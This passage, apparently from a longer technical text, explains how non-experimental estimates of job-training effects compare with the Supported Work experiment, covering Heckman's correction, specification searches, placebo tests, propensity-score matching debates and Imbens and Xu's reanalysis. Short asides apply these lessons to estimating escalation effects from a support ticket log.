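All these methods fail if there is an unrecorded confounder, such as motivation. James Heckman's two-step model tries to correct for it. The model assumes that a person enrols if γZ + η is above zero, where Z stands for recorded variables, γ for their weights and η for unrecorded influences. Earnings have an unrecorded part of their own, u. If u and η jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the average of u among people with given Z is proportional to

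H = φ(γZ) / Φ(γZ) for trainees, and
H = −φ(γZ) / (1 − Φ(γZ)) for the comparison group,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. The first step estimates γ from who enrolled. The second adds H to the earnings regression, where it absorbs the hidden difference between the groups.

The model works best with a variable that affects enrolment but has no direct effect on earnings. Without one, it can separate the effect of training from H only through the exact curve of the formula. LaLonde tried several candidates, with these results:

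| Variables assumed not to affect earnings directly | Men, PSID-1 | Men, CPS-1 | Women, PSID-1 | Women, CPS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status, city residence, 1976 employment, children, AFDC (women only) | −1,333 | −22 | 1,129 | 1,102 |
| 1976 employment, children, AFDC | – | – | 1,256 | 439 |
| 1976 employment, children | −1,161 | 13 | 1,564 | 552 |
| None | −667 | 213 | 1,747 | 805 |
| Experimental effect | 886 | 886 | 851 | 851 |

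Most of these come closer to the experiment than the fullest regressions did. For men, the coefficient on H was clearly negative every time, meaning that those more likely to enrol for unrecorded reasons also earned less, which fits a programme for people in trouble. But the men's estimates still span $1,546 and the women's $1,308, and the candidate variables are hard to defend. Having children, for instance, could easily affect what a woman earns. Calónico and Smith add that nobody living outside a metropolitan area could be a trainee, and that LaLonde should have weighted the first step because trainees make up a far larger share of his data than of the population.

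### Specification searches

An analyst could have reported a statistically significant gain or loss for the men, depending on the comparison group and method. Difference-in-differences with CPS-1 gives a gain of $1,714, with a standard error of $452. Holding 1975 earnings constant with PSID-1 gives a loss of $2,380, with a standard error of $680.

Each combination of variables, formula and sample is a specification, and trying many before keeping one is a specification search. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fitted "many, perhaps thousands" of models and reported the ones they liked. Standard errors and significance tests lose their meaning after a search, because they assume that the analyst chose the specification before seeing the results. An honest analyst can do this too. Someone who expects a positive effect, gets a negative one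 and adds a variable until the sign changes may sincerely believe that the variable belonged there from the start.

Leamer called many of the choices "whimsical", because an analyst could just as well have made them differently. His example was the death penalty in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all his variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined researchers who disagreed about which variables a model must include. One kept the economic variables, such as income and unemployment, in every model but was free to drop or combine the rest. That researcher's estimates ranged from 26 fewer murders per execution to 12 more. Another kept the punishment variables as well, and the estimates ranged only from 10 to 16 fewer murders.

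Leamer proposed that researchers report such ranges and trust a conclusion only if it holds across all reasonable assumptions. McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) replied in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that this was as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace, because someone still has to decide which variables are open to doubt. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) agree that showing how results vary has helped, but they credit most of the later progress to better research designs, including randomised trials. They count LaLonde's paper as a landmark in the move to those designs.

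Ranges of this kind are also limited because every model in them can share the same bias. Leamer distinguished sampling error from the error of a wrong model, which more data can't reduce or reveal. Estimates from the support company's log have this second kind of error when the difficulty column is missing. LaLonde could measure it because he had an experiment to compare with. His raw estimate using 15,992 men from the CPS had a standard error of only $562 but missed the experimental effect by $9,756.

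Job-training researchers already knew that their estimates depended on the statistical specification. LaLonde noted in a 1984 draft that they had produced dozens of studies of federal programmes by the late 1970s. According to Bell and colleagues, a review of the studies of one large programme found that their conclusions varied considerably with the methods used. Without an experiment, nobody could say which were right. Developers who learn several policies from one log face a similar problem when choosing among them.

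### Whether earlier earnings could identify the right model

Analysts could reject some specifications by testing them on earnings from before the training, which is now called a placebo test. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed what people earned in 1975, so a sound method should find no effect on that year's earnings. The men's regression with PSID-1 fails this test, with an "effect" of −$7,624.

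An estimate can fail the test and still be close to the experimental estimate. One comparison group for the women, also called PSID-2, consisted of 173 women who had received AFDC in 1975. Regression with this group puts the effect of training at $870, which is $19 from the experimental estimate. But it fails the test, because the same regression shows that the trainees earned $1,515 less than similar women before the programme began. LaLonde thought few economists would have reported the $870, and it would have been right to reject it, because it was close only by luck.

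The test also could not settle which of the remaining methods to use. The more plausible ones control for 1975 earnings, and LaLonde had no earlier calendar year to test them on. These methods' estimates for men range from −$2,380 to $1,466.

LaLonde's most troubling case was a group that passed. The women's PSID-3 group contained 118 women who had received AFDC in 1975 and weren't working when interviewed in 1976. Average earnings, in dollars, developed as follows:

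| Year | Trainees | Real controls | PSID-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 895 | 877 | 937 |
| 1976 | 1,794 | 646 | 665 |
| 1977 | 6,143 | 1,518 | 891 |
| 1978 | 4,526 | 2,885 | 1,631 |
| 1979 | 4,670 | 3,819 | 1,602 |

Using the PSID-3 women as the comparison group gives estimates of the effect of training that are about $2,100 too high, even though an analyst would have had every reason to trust them. In 1975 these women look as good a match for the trainees as the real controls do. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the gap in that year's earnings is $100, which is well within chance. All seven methods also give similar estimates, between $2,915 and $3,145. The estimates are too high because the real controls went on to find work and the PSID-3 women mostly didn't. By 1979 the two groups' earnings differed by more than five standard errors.

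Calónico and Smith leave PSID-3 out of their analysis. The experiment began admitting women in January 1976, so they regard selecting women by their employment in 1976 as selecting on an outcome. The objection is fair in principle, but it probably can't explain the whole error. On average, women entered the experiment around the end of 1976, so for most of them the spring of that year came before the lottery. The PSID-3 women were also about 41 on average, against 33 for the trainees, and the adjustment for age may not have been enough. Another possible reason is that every woman in the control group had applied for a job programme, while the survey group included women who may not have been looking for work. That difference would not show up in the 1975 earnings records, because hardly anyone in either group was earning much.

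### Heckman and Hotz's reply

In *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, Heckman and Hotz (1989) objected that the pessimists about nonexperimental methods had never discussed how to choose systematically among competing estimates. Heckman and Hotz tested each method's assumptions on several years of pre-programme earnings and discarded the methods that failed.

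Bell and colleagues explain that with two years of earnings data from before training, an analyst can test a method that assumes fixed differences between people. If that assumption holds, the earnings of trainees and the comparison group should have moved in parallel between those years. In the full Supported Work sample, male trainees' average earnings fell from $2,860 to $1,472 over the two years before training. Simple difference-in-differences would fail this test unless the comparison group's earnings fell by a similar amount. With three years of earlier data, the analyst can also test methods that let each person's earnings follow a steady trend.

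In Heckman and Hotz's reanalysis of the Supported Work data, the tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment. Heckman and co-authors had already found in 1987 that, for young high-school dropouts and adult women, the estimators that passed the tests led to the same conclusion about the programme as the experiment did. They called the recent attacks on non-experimental methods premature. LaLonde had acknowledged that with more years of earnings data, the tests might have helped an economist avoid the bad estimates.

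Estimates agree more easily on whether a programme raises earnings than on how much, though. Two estimates can both show a gain while only one is large enough to justify the programme's cost. Imbens and Xu point out that several methods may pass the tests while resting on different assumptions, with no clear way to choose among them. They think this is why the approach had little influence on later work. Bell and colleagues note that other researchers who tried the tests didn't find them helpful. Tests on earlier years also can't detect a difference that only starts to matter later, as happened in PSID-3.

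Later researchers have revised some of LaLonde's figures. His data on the women were lost, and when Calónico and Smith rebuilt them from the original surveys, they got somewhat larger comparison groups and smaller errors. Regression with controls for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race came within $200 of the experimental estimate for both groups they used. They also believe that the men's PSID-1 group contains some people twice. A well-known reanalysis of the men's data, using propensity scores, was much more favourable to non-experimental methods than LaLonde had been.

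Bell and colleagues write that a preference for experiments grew rapidly in Congress and the executive branch after LaLonde's results and similar ones by Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard. In the late 1980s, before economists had settled the argument, the US Department of Labor sponsored a $23 million study of its main training programme that included a randomised experiment. The department set aside about $5 million of that to study how people came to enrol and to find out when estimates without randomisation could be trusted.

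## How the answer changed with the sample

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, got nearly the right answer from the same two surveys that had given LaLonde such poor estimates. They compared male trainees with men from the surveys and estimated that training had raised the trainees' earnings by between $1,582 and $1,713 a year. The experimental estimate for the same trainees was $1,794. Unlike LaLonde, they used propensity scores to decide whom to compare, and they left out more than a third of his trainees. The dispute that followed was largely about how much each change contributed to the result.

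### Matching on the propensity score

One substitute for a control group is to match each trainee with a survey respondent who has the same recorded characteristics. This soon becomes impossible as the number of characteristics grows, because ten yes-or-no characteristics already make 1,024 combinations. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that it is enough to match on a single number, the propensity score. Among people with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in trainees and survey respondents, so if unconfoundedness holds given all the characteristics, it also holds given the score.

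Analysts don't know the scores and have to estimate them. Dehejia and Wahba (2002), in *Propensity Score Matching Methods For Non-Experimental Causal Studies*, describe the procedure in most detail:

1. Pool the trainees with one comparison group and fit a logistic regression that predicts who is a trainee from age, schooling, race, marital status and earlier earnings.
2. Sort everyone by estimated score, divide them into bands (strata), and test whether trainees and comparison men in the same stratum differ in any recorded characteristic. If they differ in one stratum, split it. If a characteristic stays unbalanced in many strata, add its square or its interactions with other characteristics to the regression and start again.
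3. Discard comparison men whose scores are below the lowest or above the highest trainee's.
4. Estimate the effect on 1978 earnings, by stratification or by matching.

Stratification takes the difference in average earnings within each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of trainees:

ATT = Σₛ (nₛ / N) × (average earnings of trainees in s − average earnings of comparison men in s),

where nₛ is the number of trainees in stratum s and N the number of all trainees. Matching pairs each trainee with the comparison man whose score is nearest, and the same man can serve for several trainees.

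The 1978 earnings are used only in the last step, so an analyst can revise the regression many times without seeing how each revision changes the answer, unlike in the specification searches that Leamer complained about.

Step 3 removed 12,611 of the 15,992 men in CPS-1, and 1,333 of the 2,490 in Dehejia and Wahba's copy of PSID-1. Of the men who remained, 2,969 from the CPS and 928 from the PSID had scores below 0.05, so most still had little in common with the trainees. When the PSID was the comparison group, more than half of the trainees had scores above 0.8, but only seven of the comparison men did.

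Ordinary regression keeps all the men that this procedure discards. As Calónico and Smith explain, they can largely determine the shape of the fitted formula, which may then fit badly in the part of the data where the trainees are. The estimates for men, in dollars a year, were:

| Method | PSID-1 | CPS-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −15,205 | −8,498 |
| Regression | 731 | 972 |
| Stratification | 1,608 | 1,713 |
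| Matching | 1,691 | 1,582 |
| Stratification, without 1974 earnings | −869 | 1,234 |
| Matching, without 1974 earnings | 1,727 | 1,402 |
| Experiment | 1,794 | 1,794 |

The four propensity-score estimates that use 1974 earnings probably came close to the benchmark partly by luck. Their standard errors range from $1,069 to $2,209, far larger than their distances from the benchmark. The matched PSID group had only 56 men, so each was matched to more than three trainees on average.

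Leaving out 1974 earnings worsened the estimates most when the comparison group came from the PSID. Stratification then gave estimates from −$1,023 to $482, depending on which of the three PSID groups Dehejia and Wahba used and whether they adjusted for remaining differences. A man who earned nothing in 1975 may have just lost a good job or been out of work for much longer, and his 1974 earnings help distinguish the two.

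Dehejia and Wahba point out that an analyst without an experiment could have noticed that the data were missing a confounder. If the data contain every confounder, different comparison groups should produce similar estimates, and the PSID and CPS estimates differed. But an analyst who used only matching on the two large groups would have found $1,727 and $1,402 and seen no cause for concern.

The choice of matching method also mattered more with the PSID. In 2002, Dehejia and Wahba tried matching each comparison man to at most one trainee. With CPS-1 the average difference between matched men was still $1,559 to $1,605, but with PSID-1 the estimates fell to between −$916 and $77. PSID-1 had few suitable men, and once they had been used, the remaining trainees were matched with men who had earned far more before the programme.

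In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen object to matching on the score at all. One man might have a score of 0.3 because he is young and another because he earned little, so men with equal scores can still be very different. Matching on the score imitates an experiment that randomises everyone together, which makes the groups alike only on average, while other kinds of matching imitate an experiment that randomises within sets of similar people. They find that matching on the score often makes the groups less alike and the results more dependent on the analyst's model.

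### Whom the 1999 sample left out

LaLonde had 1975 earnings for all his men but 1974 earnings for only some. Dehejia and Wahba kept the men who had entered the experiment early enough for their records to cover 1974, plus later entrants known to have been out of work beforehand. More precisely, according to Calónico and Smith, men with earnings 13 to 24 months before the lottery stayed in the sample only if they entered between January and April 1976, while men with no earnings in that period stayed in regardless of when they entered. This left 185 of the 297 trainees and 260 of the 425 controls.

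The rule uses only information from before the lottery, so the remaining trainees and controls are still comparable, and the experiment still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect on them, though not on all of LaLonde's men. The experimental effect in this 1974-earnings sample is $1,794, twice the $886 for the full sample. Dehejia and Wahba attribute the increase to a larger effect on men who joined early or had been unemployed. Because the rule kept almost equal shares of trainees and controls (62% and 61%), the two figures also imply an effect of roughly −$600 on the men it left out. That group included only 112 trainees, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

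The new sample can't fully explain the success. Dehejia and Wahba also ran LaLonde's regressions on it, with 1974 earnings added, and the best of these regressions still missed the benchmark by about $1,000 for five of the six comparison groups.

Cleaning a log can change the question in the same way. Suppose the support company's log has complete customer histories mainly for hard tickets, and a developer drops every ticket with an incomplete history. The estimated effect of escalation on the solution rate would then be nearly 20 percentage points. That estimate would be correct for the remaining tickets, but an agent that escalated every ticket would raise the solution rate by only 12.5 points.

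### Smith and Todd's third sample

The 1999 rule treated men with and without earlier earnings differently. Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, also tested the method on a sample without that asymmetry. According to Calónico and Smith, this early sample contained every man who entered between January and April 1976, regardless of earlier earnings, with 108 trainees and 142 controls. The experimental effect is higher still, at $2,717, though with a standard error of $956.

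The early sample is part of the 1974-earnings sample, which is part of LaLonde's. The two rules imply that the other 77 trainees in the 1974-earnings sample had no earnings 13 to 24 months before the lottery.

Smith and Todd also measured bias directly, by comparing the experiment's controls with the survey groups. Neither had any training, so a sound method should show no difference between them. Matching was much more biased in the early sample than in the others. Calónico and Smith suggest that this sample was harder because it had a smaller share of men with no earnings before the lottery.

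Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, a reply to Smith and Todd, contains figures that show how large such errors can be. He took the regression formulas he had chosen for the 1974-earnings sample and applied them to the other two. The resulting estimates differ from the experimental effects by these amounts, in dollars:

| Comparison group | LaLonde's sample | 1974-earnings sample | Early sample |
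|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | −2,305 | −205 | −2,533 |
| PSID | −923 | +75 | −1,223 |

Smith and Todd concluded that the estimates were highly sensitive to the sample and to the variables in the score, and that matching is potentially useful but not a general solution. In a blunter earlier draft, they found "little support" for recent claims that matching was generally reliable, and named Dehejia and Wahba as an example. Dehejia replied that he and Wahba had never made such a claim, and had written in 1999 that their methods "are not relevant in all situations".

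The method that did best in Smith and Todd's comparison combines matching with difference-in-differences. For each trainee, it calculates

(trainee's earnings after − trainee's earnings before) − (match's earnings after − match's earnings before),

and the average over all trainees is the estimate. If the comparison men live in places where the same job pays $1,000 more, ordinary matching understates the effect of training by $1,000. Here that gap cancels out, because it is the same in both years.

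Smith and Todd think there were two such gaps. Participants and comparison men lived in different places, and the experiment and the surveys measured earnings differently.

### Dehejia's defence of the method

Dehejia objects that Smith and Todd took propensity-score formulas chosen for one sample and used them on two others. A formula is supposed to balance the characteristics of the groups the analyst is comparing, and the old formulas did not do this in the new samples. The share of black men remained unbalanced in all four new combinations of sample and survey. Schooling also remained unbalanced in one of them, and marital status in another.

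He therefore chose a new specification for each of the six combinations. He also tried each specification on the other two samples, to see how much the answer moved. The results of nearest-neighbour matching, in dollars with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | LaLonde's sample | 1974-earnings sample | Early sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 886 (472) | 1,794 (633) | 2,717 (956) |
| CPS, own specification | 880 (817) | 1,589 (897) | 2,705 (1,474) |
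| CPS, borrowed specifications | −1,419 and −473 | 1,283 and 1,867 | −77 and 184 |
| PSID, own specification | 863 (1,020) | 1,869 (951) | 2,711 (1,402) |
| PSID, borrowed specifications | −37 and 247 | 1,313 and 1,991 | 417 and 1,494 |

Four of the six estimates with their own specifications are within $25 of the experimental benchmark, which is closer than even an unbiased method would be expected to get. Random noise alone would make each of these four differ from the benchmark with a standard deviation of at least about $670, even after allowing for the trainees it shares with the benchmark. An unbiased estimate would therefore fall within $25 at most about 3% of the time.

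Dehejia writes that choosing a specification by balance is not data mining, because the analyst never looks at the outcomes. That is true of the procedure he describes, but several specifications can balance the same sample. The analyst still has to choose one, and the experimental results were already known.

Another of his checks suggests that balancing the sample isn't enough to get the $880. He considered every specification with up to four squares or interactions, kept those that substantially balanced the sample, and looked at the ten that fitted best after a penalty for extra terms. The ten estimates clustered around the benchmark for the 1974-earnings sample, but for LaLonde's sample they were neither close to it nor centred on it.

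Dehejia argues that a careful analyst with no experiment to consult would have varied the specification and seen the CPS estimates for LaLonde's men range from −$1,419 to $880. That analyst would have given up on propensity scores for this sample rather than rely on the $880. In the 1974-earnings sample, the same exercise gives estimates from $1,283 to $1,867, and the analyst would have accepted the result. On this view, the instability that Smith and Todd found is a sign that the method isn't working.

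This is persuasive for LaLonde's men, since nobody should act on estimates when some show training helping and others show it harming. The 1974-earnings sample also supports him. Across three papers, matching gave estimates of $1,582, $1,360 and $1,589 with CPS-1, and $1,691, $1,890 and $1,869 with PSID-1.

It is less clear when an analyst should heed the warning. Dehejia sees no reason to expect a borrowed specification to balance a new sample, and he allows analysts to disregard alternatives that balance it clearly worse. Dehejia and Wahba had done this in 2002, when simpler specifications moved their CPS estimate to between $1,037 and $1,874. They advised readers to keep the full specification because only it balanced the sample. An analyst using LaLonde's sample of men could have made the same argument to dismiss the borrowed specifications and keep the $880 estimate. The ten-specification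 check is fairer because it compares only specifications that pass the balance test.

In the early sample, the ten estimates from that fairer check were closer together than those from the borrowed specifications, but they were about $1,000 too low. LaLonde's PSID-3 estimates for women also agreed with one another but were wrong. Close agreement is therefore only a weak reason to accept an estimate, although large swings between specifications are a good reason to reject one.

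The three samples also overlap too much to count as three separate successes for the warning. Dehejia himself limits the claim to the Supported Work data. He adds that evaluations of job training need at least two years of earnings data from before the training, which LaLonde's full sample didn't have.

### Whether the conclusions held for women

All of these studies used data on the men. Calónico and Smith rebuilt the data on the women, so they could repeat both reanalyses on people who had gone through the same programme at the same time. Few women had entered by April 1976, so Calónico and Smith adapted the rules for both smaller samples to include women with earlier earnings who entered at any time that year.

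They measured bias, as Smith and Todd had, by comparing controls with survey respondents. These are the results of nearest-neighbour matching for earnings in 1979, in dollars:

| | LaLonde's sample | 1974-earnings sample | Early sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees and controls | 600 and 585 | 526 and 514 | 285 and 279 |
| Experimental effect | 821 | 789 | 1,247 |
| Bias with PSID-1 | 971 | 1,020 | 761 |
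| Bias with PSID-2 | 580 | 871 | 130 |
| Bias with PSID-1, difference-in-differences | 815 | 991 | 658 |
| Bias with PSID-2, difference-in-differences | 385 | 773 | 0 |

The bias for women is smallest in the early sample, where the bias for men was largest. Matching also loses its advantage over regression. In the two larger samples, regression with the same two years of earlier earnings was off by only $166 to $281. Matching's errors were often as large as the effect of training, and Calónico and Smith consider them too large for anyone to rely on the estimates.

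They think the results differed because the women's earnings fell less sharply before the programme and the women were more alike. In LaLonde's sample, only 148 of the 679 women in PSID-1 had propensity scores below the lowest trainee's, while more than half of the PSID men did in the 1999 analysis. Matching helps most when a comparison group has many people unlike the trainees, and this group had fewer.

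In all three samples, the bias was smaller with PSID-2, the group of AFDC recipients, so it seems sensible to choose a comparison group using the programme's own entry rules.

Difference-in-differences also reduced the bias in the women's estimates, but typically by only about $100. This counts against Smith and Todd's explanation for the men's bias. If location and the measurement of earnings had caused most of it, they should have caused much of the women's bias too. Calónico and Smith (the same Smith) now think researchers should look for an explanation specific to men.

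Many of these differences could be due to chance, since the standard errors of the biases in the table range from about $570 to $900. Calónico and Smith would like researchers to stop using the Supported Work data as the standard test of new methods and find a larger data set.

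## Which checks told good estimates from bad ones

Imbens and Xu returned to the Supported Work data with methods developed since 1986. They asked whether these methods could reproduce the experiment's results, and whether an analyst without an experiment could have known when to trust them. They mainly used the 1974-earnings sample, as most methodological studies do. They compared its 185 trainees with the men in CPS-1 and PSID-1 on ten recorded variables: age, schooling, dropping out of high school, marriage, being black, being Hispanic, and earnings and unemployment in both 1974 and 1975.

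### Ten estimators

One of the ten estimators is the raw difference in average earnings. The other nine adjust for the recorded variables in different ways:

- Three predict what the trainees would have earned without training. Linear regression uses one formula for everyone, and regression with interactions in effect fits separate formulas to trainees and comparison men. The third uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a linear formula misses.
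- Matching pairs each trainee with the five most similar comparison men and corrects for the differences that remain.
- Three give more weight to comparison men who resemble the trainees. Propensity weighting takes the weights from estimated propensity scores. Covariate balancing chooses the scores so that the weighted groups have similar characteristics, and entropy balancing looks for such weights directly.
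- Two combine prediction and weighting, like the doubly robust estimator described earlier. Double machine learning does this with a regression that shrinks unhelpful variables towards zero, and the doubly robust forest does it with random forests.

Imbens and Xu ran all ten on the full samples and again after trimming away people with no counterpart in the other group. Imbens and Xu trimmed in three steps:

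1. Pool the trainees, the experiment's controls and the survey men, and estimate each person's probability of belonging to the experiment.
2. Drop everyone whose probability is above 0.9 (with the CPS) or 0.8 (with the PSID). Only four CPS men and nine PSID men scored that high, so trainees above the cut-off had almost nobody to be compared with.
3. Estimate the scores again without the controls, match each remaining trainee with one survey man, and discard the other survey men.

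The controls who remain after the second step provide a new experimental benchmark for the remaining trainees. An analyst without an experiment would have no controls to pool and would need a simpler version of the procedure.

The estimated effects on 1978 earnings, in dollars, were:

| Estimator | CPS | CPS, trimmed | PSID | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1,794 | 1,911 | 1,794 | 306 |
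| Raw difference | −8,498 | 1,484 | −15,205 | −1,505 |
| Linear regression | 1,066 | 1,751 | 4 | −1,940 |
| Regression with interactions | 1,133 | 1,507 | 688 | −1,511 |
| Random forest | 1,074 | 1,460 | 837 | −1,429 |
| Matching | 1,729 | 2,138 | 2,255 | −1,565 |
| Propensity weighting | 1,224 | 1,398 | 665 | −2,038 |
| Covariate balancing | 1,410 | 1,471 | 2,438 | −1,885 |
| Entropy balancing | 1,406 | 1,472 | 2,420 | −1,777 |
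| Double machine learning | 1,023 | 1,803 | 45 | −1,806 |
| Doubly robust forest | 1,550 | 1,440 | 1,512 | −1,957 |

### What trimming achieved

Trimming changed the raw difference most. With the CPS, it went from −$8,498 to $1,484, so choosing comparable men made nearly all of the correction that the more elaborate methods make. The nine adjusted estimates averaged about $1,600 after trimming. Eight were below the $1,911 benchmark, but the gap is small relative to the benchmark's standard error of $738.

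Trimming the comparison group causes only a modest loss of precision, because the main limit was the number of trainees. Under a simple formula that Imbens and Xu give, cutting the CPS group by 99%, to 185 men, raises the standard error of a difference in averages by 41%. (They put the increase at about 30%, but that is how much the standard error falls when going from the trimmed group back to the full one.) They conclude that when overlap is as poor as in these samples, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

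Trimming can also change whose effect the analyst is estimating. With the CPS it removed only 22 trainees, but with the PSID it removed 105, or 57%, and the experimental effect on those who remained was $306, compared with $1,794 for all the trainees. The men without a counterpart in the PSID may therefore have benefited most. They gained around $2,900 on average if the experiment's figures are taken at face value, but those figures are noisy, and the $306 has a standard error of $986.

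### Why agreement between methods proved little

After trimming, all nine adjusted estimates of the effect of training with the PSID were between −$2,038 and −$1,429. Their range had shrunk from more than $2,400 to about $600, and an analyst could easily have taken this as a sign that the loss was real. But the experiment found a small gain for the same trainees. With so few men left, the gap of about $2,000 between the estimates and the experiment is within sampling error, so this sample doesn't prove that the estimates are biased.

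LaLonde's full sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, gives stronger evidence. With the trimmed CPS group, the experimental effect was $802, but the nine adjusted estimates fell between −$604 and −$330, closer together than in any other job-training sample. With the trimmed PSID group, the experimental effect was $569, but the adjusted estimates fell between −$4,688 and −$3,153. Chance is not a plausible explanation for errors that large.

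The nine methods agree because they all estimate the same quantity, the difference in earnings between trainees and comparison men with the same recorded characteristics. Good overlap makes this difference easy to estimate, but the difference equals the ATT only under unconfoundedness. If the two groups also differ in something unrecorded, all nine methods will have much the same bias.

For the women, the estimates were better before trimming. Using the data that Calónico and Smith rebuilt, Imbens and Xu got adjusted estimates of $775 to $1,229 with the PSID, when the experimental effect was $821. After trimming, they got $359 to $673, when the experimental effect was $785. Trimming can't be relied on to bring an estimate closer to the truth, although all of these differences could be due to chance.

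### The placebo test on 1975 earnings

Imbens and Xu also used the ten estimators to measure the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before it began. LaLonde had run the same kind of test, but his data had no earlier year to adjust for. The 1974-earnings sample does, so this was a fairer test. They removed 1975 earnings and unemployment from the list of recorded variables, because a method that holds 1975 earnings constant would find no difference in them by construction. They also repeated the trimming without those two variables. The results, in dollars, were:

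| | CPS | CPS, trimmed | PSID | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 265 | 274 | 265 | −210 |
| Lowest adjusted estimate | −1,587 | −1,689 | −4,347 | −4,229 |
| Highest adjusted estimate | −1,097 | −1,231 | −1,914 | −3,456 |

The experiment passes, since its small differences are well within what chance would produce, but every non-experimental estimate fails. Even the smallest failure is large compared with these men's average earnings in 1975, which were about $1,530.

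A failed test has two possible explanations. Some unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, may affect both enrolment and earnings, in which case the main estimates are biased too. Or the missing confounder may be 1975 earnings themselves, in which case the main estimates could still be right, because they adjust for 1975 earnings. The test can't distinguish these cases, so a failure leaves the analyst without support for unconfoundedness but doesn't disprove it.

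The test therefore rejected both the CPS estimates, which were close to the experimental benchmark, and the PSID estimates, which were not. An analyst who followed it strictly would not have reported an effect from these data. Imbens and Xu think that would have been right, and that the well-known success with the CPS may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". They call the combination of this sample and the CPS an outlier, because none of their other combinations reproduced the experiment as well. Both the test failures and the errors in the main estimates were smaller with the CPS than with the PSID, but two surveys are too few to show that the size of a failure predicts the size of an error.

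For the women, whether the data passed the test depended on the estimator. Training can't have changed how many children a woman had in 1975, and the experiment shows almost no difference. Linear regression and double machine learning also gave differences small enough to be chance. The doubly robust forest estimated that trainees had 0.74 fewer children than similar women in the PSID, with a standard error of 0.15. Passing the test did not reliably identify accurate estimates of the effect on earnings. The two methods that passed most clearly also produced the most accurate estimates, $808 and $775 against a benchmark of $821, but on the trimmed sample they passed again and missed the benchmark by more than $400.

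Imbens and Xu also ran a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. They compared the confounder's strength with that of 1975 earnings and kept only people with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the 1974-earnings sample, the analysis correctly indicated that the CPS estimate deserved more trust than the PSID estimate. A confounder three times as strong as 1975 earnings would only lower the CPS estimate from $1,900 to $1,800, while one as strong as 1975 earnings would change the PSID estimate from $2,500 to −$271.

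But the same analysis would have been little help with LaLonde's full sample, because it takes the trimming rule as given, and the sign of the estimated effect depended on that rule. The estimates were $740 with the CPS and $730 with the PSID, and even a confounder of triple strength would have left both positive. Linear regression on the samples trimmed by the three-step procedure had given −$369 and −$3,153.

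### A study that passes the test

Imbens and Xu contrast these results with a 2001 study in which Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote used the Massachusetts state lottery to test whether people who win money earn less from work afterwards. The sample has 43 big winners, who received more than $100,000 a year, and 194 small winners, who received less, all in yearly instalments over 20 years or more. The comparison group is 259 season-ticket holders who won a single prize of $100 to $5,000.

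Although the draw is random, winners and non-winners may still differ. People who buy more tickets win more often, season-ticket holders may differ from people who buy single tickets, and 49% of winners answered the survey, compared with 42% of the others. But the analysts knew about these differences and had recorded the number of tickets. They also had six years of earnings from before the win, so they could adjust for the first three and use the last three as placebo outcomes.

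Small winners earned $5,410 a year less than the comparison group after winning, but they had already earned $4,580 less in the three years before, so the raw difference clearly fails the placebo test. The doubly robust forest estimates the effect of a small prize at −$2,490 a year, with a placebo difference of only $180. For big prizes, it estimates −$8,280, with a placebo difference of −$40. None of the nine adjusted methods shows a placebo difference beyond chance for either group of winners.

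Here the test does help an analyst choose, since it rules out the raw comparison and supports the adjusted ones, though no experiment exists to confirm the answer. But unconfoundedness was already plausible before the test, because a draw largely decided who won. It was less plausible in the job-training data, where people had enrolled for reasons that nobody fully recorded.

### Right on average and wrong case by case

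An estimate of the average effect can tell a government whether a programme is worth keeping, but a case-by-case policy needs the CATT. Imbens and Xu estimated it for each trainee's characteristics with a causal forest, a method that uses many decision trees to find similar people and compares treated and untreated people among them. They did this once with the experiment's controls and once with the survey men:

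| Sample | Lowest and highest estimated effect with survey men ($) | Same, in the experiment ($) |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | −5,667 to 7,102 | −236 to 3,817 |
| CPS, trimmed | −2,877 to 5,758 | −218 to 4,324 |

On the full CPS sample, the doubly robust forest estimated an average effect of $1,550, close to the correct $1,794. Its estimates for individual trainees were too high for those who gained more than average and too low for those who gained less, but these errors largely cancelled in the average. It estimated a negative effect for more than a quarter of the trainees, so a policy that offered training only to people expected to gain would have turned them away. In the experiment, hardly anyone appeared to lose, and nobody appeared to lose more than $236.

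Trimming brought the two sets of estimates into rough agreement, although those based on men from the surveys were still too spread out. With the PSID, the estimates ranged from −$8,422 to $4,870 before trimming and from −$5,088 to $1,571 after it. Imbens and Xu also failed to recover the case-by-case effects in LaLonde's full sample of men and in the women's data, even though their estimate of the average effect for women was about right.

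The experimental figures are estimates from only 445 men, and the comparison shows no margins of error. The figures may also miss some of the true variation. But training is unlikely to have reduced anyone's earnings by $5,667 a year, since the trainees' average earnings before the programme were far below that.

Such errors could leave more support tickets unsolved. Suppose an analyst estimated the effect of escalation at +35 points for hard tickets and −10 for easy ones, when the true effects are +20 and +5. The average would be correct, at +12.5 points, but a policy based on the separate estimates would never escalate an easy ticket. It would solve 25 fewer of the 1,000 tickets than escalating all of them. Nobody in the job-training work measured this on an agent, but a policy learned from a log runs the same risk because it acts on the separate estimates rather than the average.

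### Where the bias came from in a larger experiment

The Department of Labor's $23 million study of training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) gave economists much better data. At four training centres, researchers also surveyed people who were eligible for the programme but had not enrolled. These people lived in the same labour markets as the experiment's controls and answered the same questionnaire. In *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998) used this data to identify the components of the bias.

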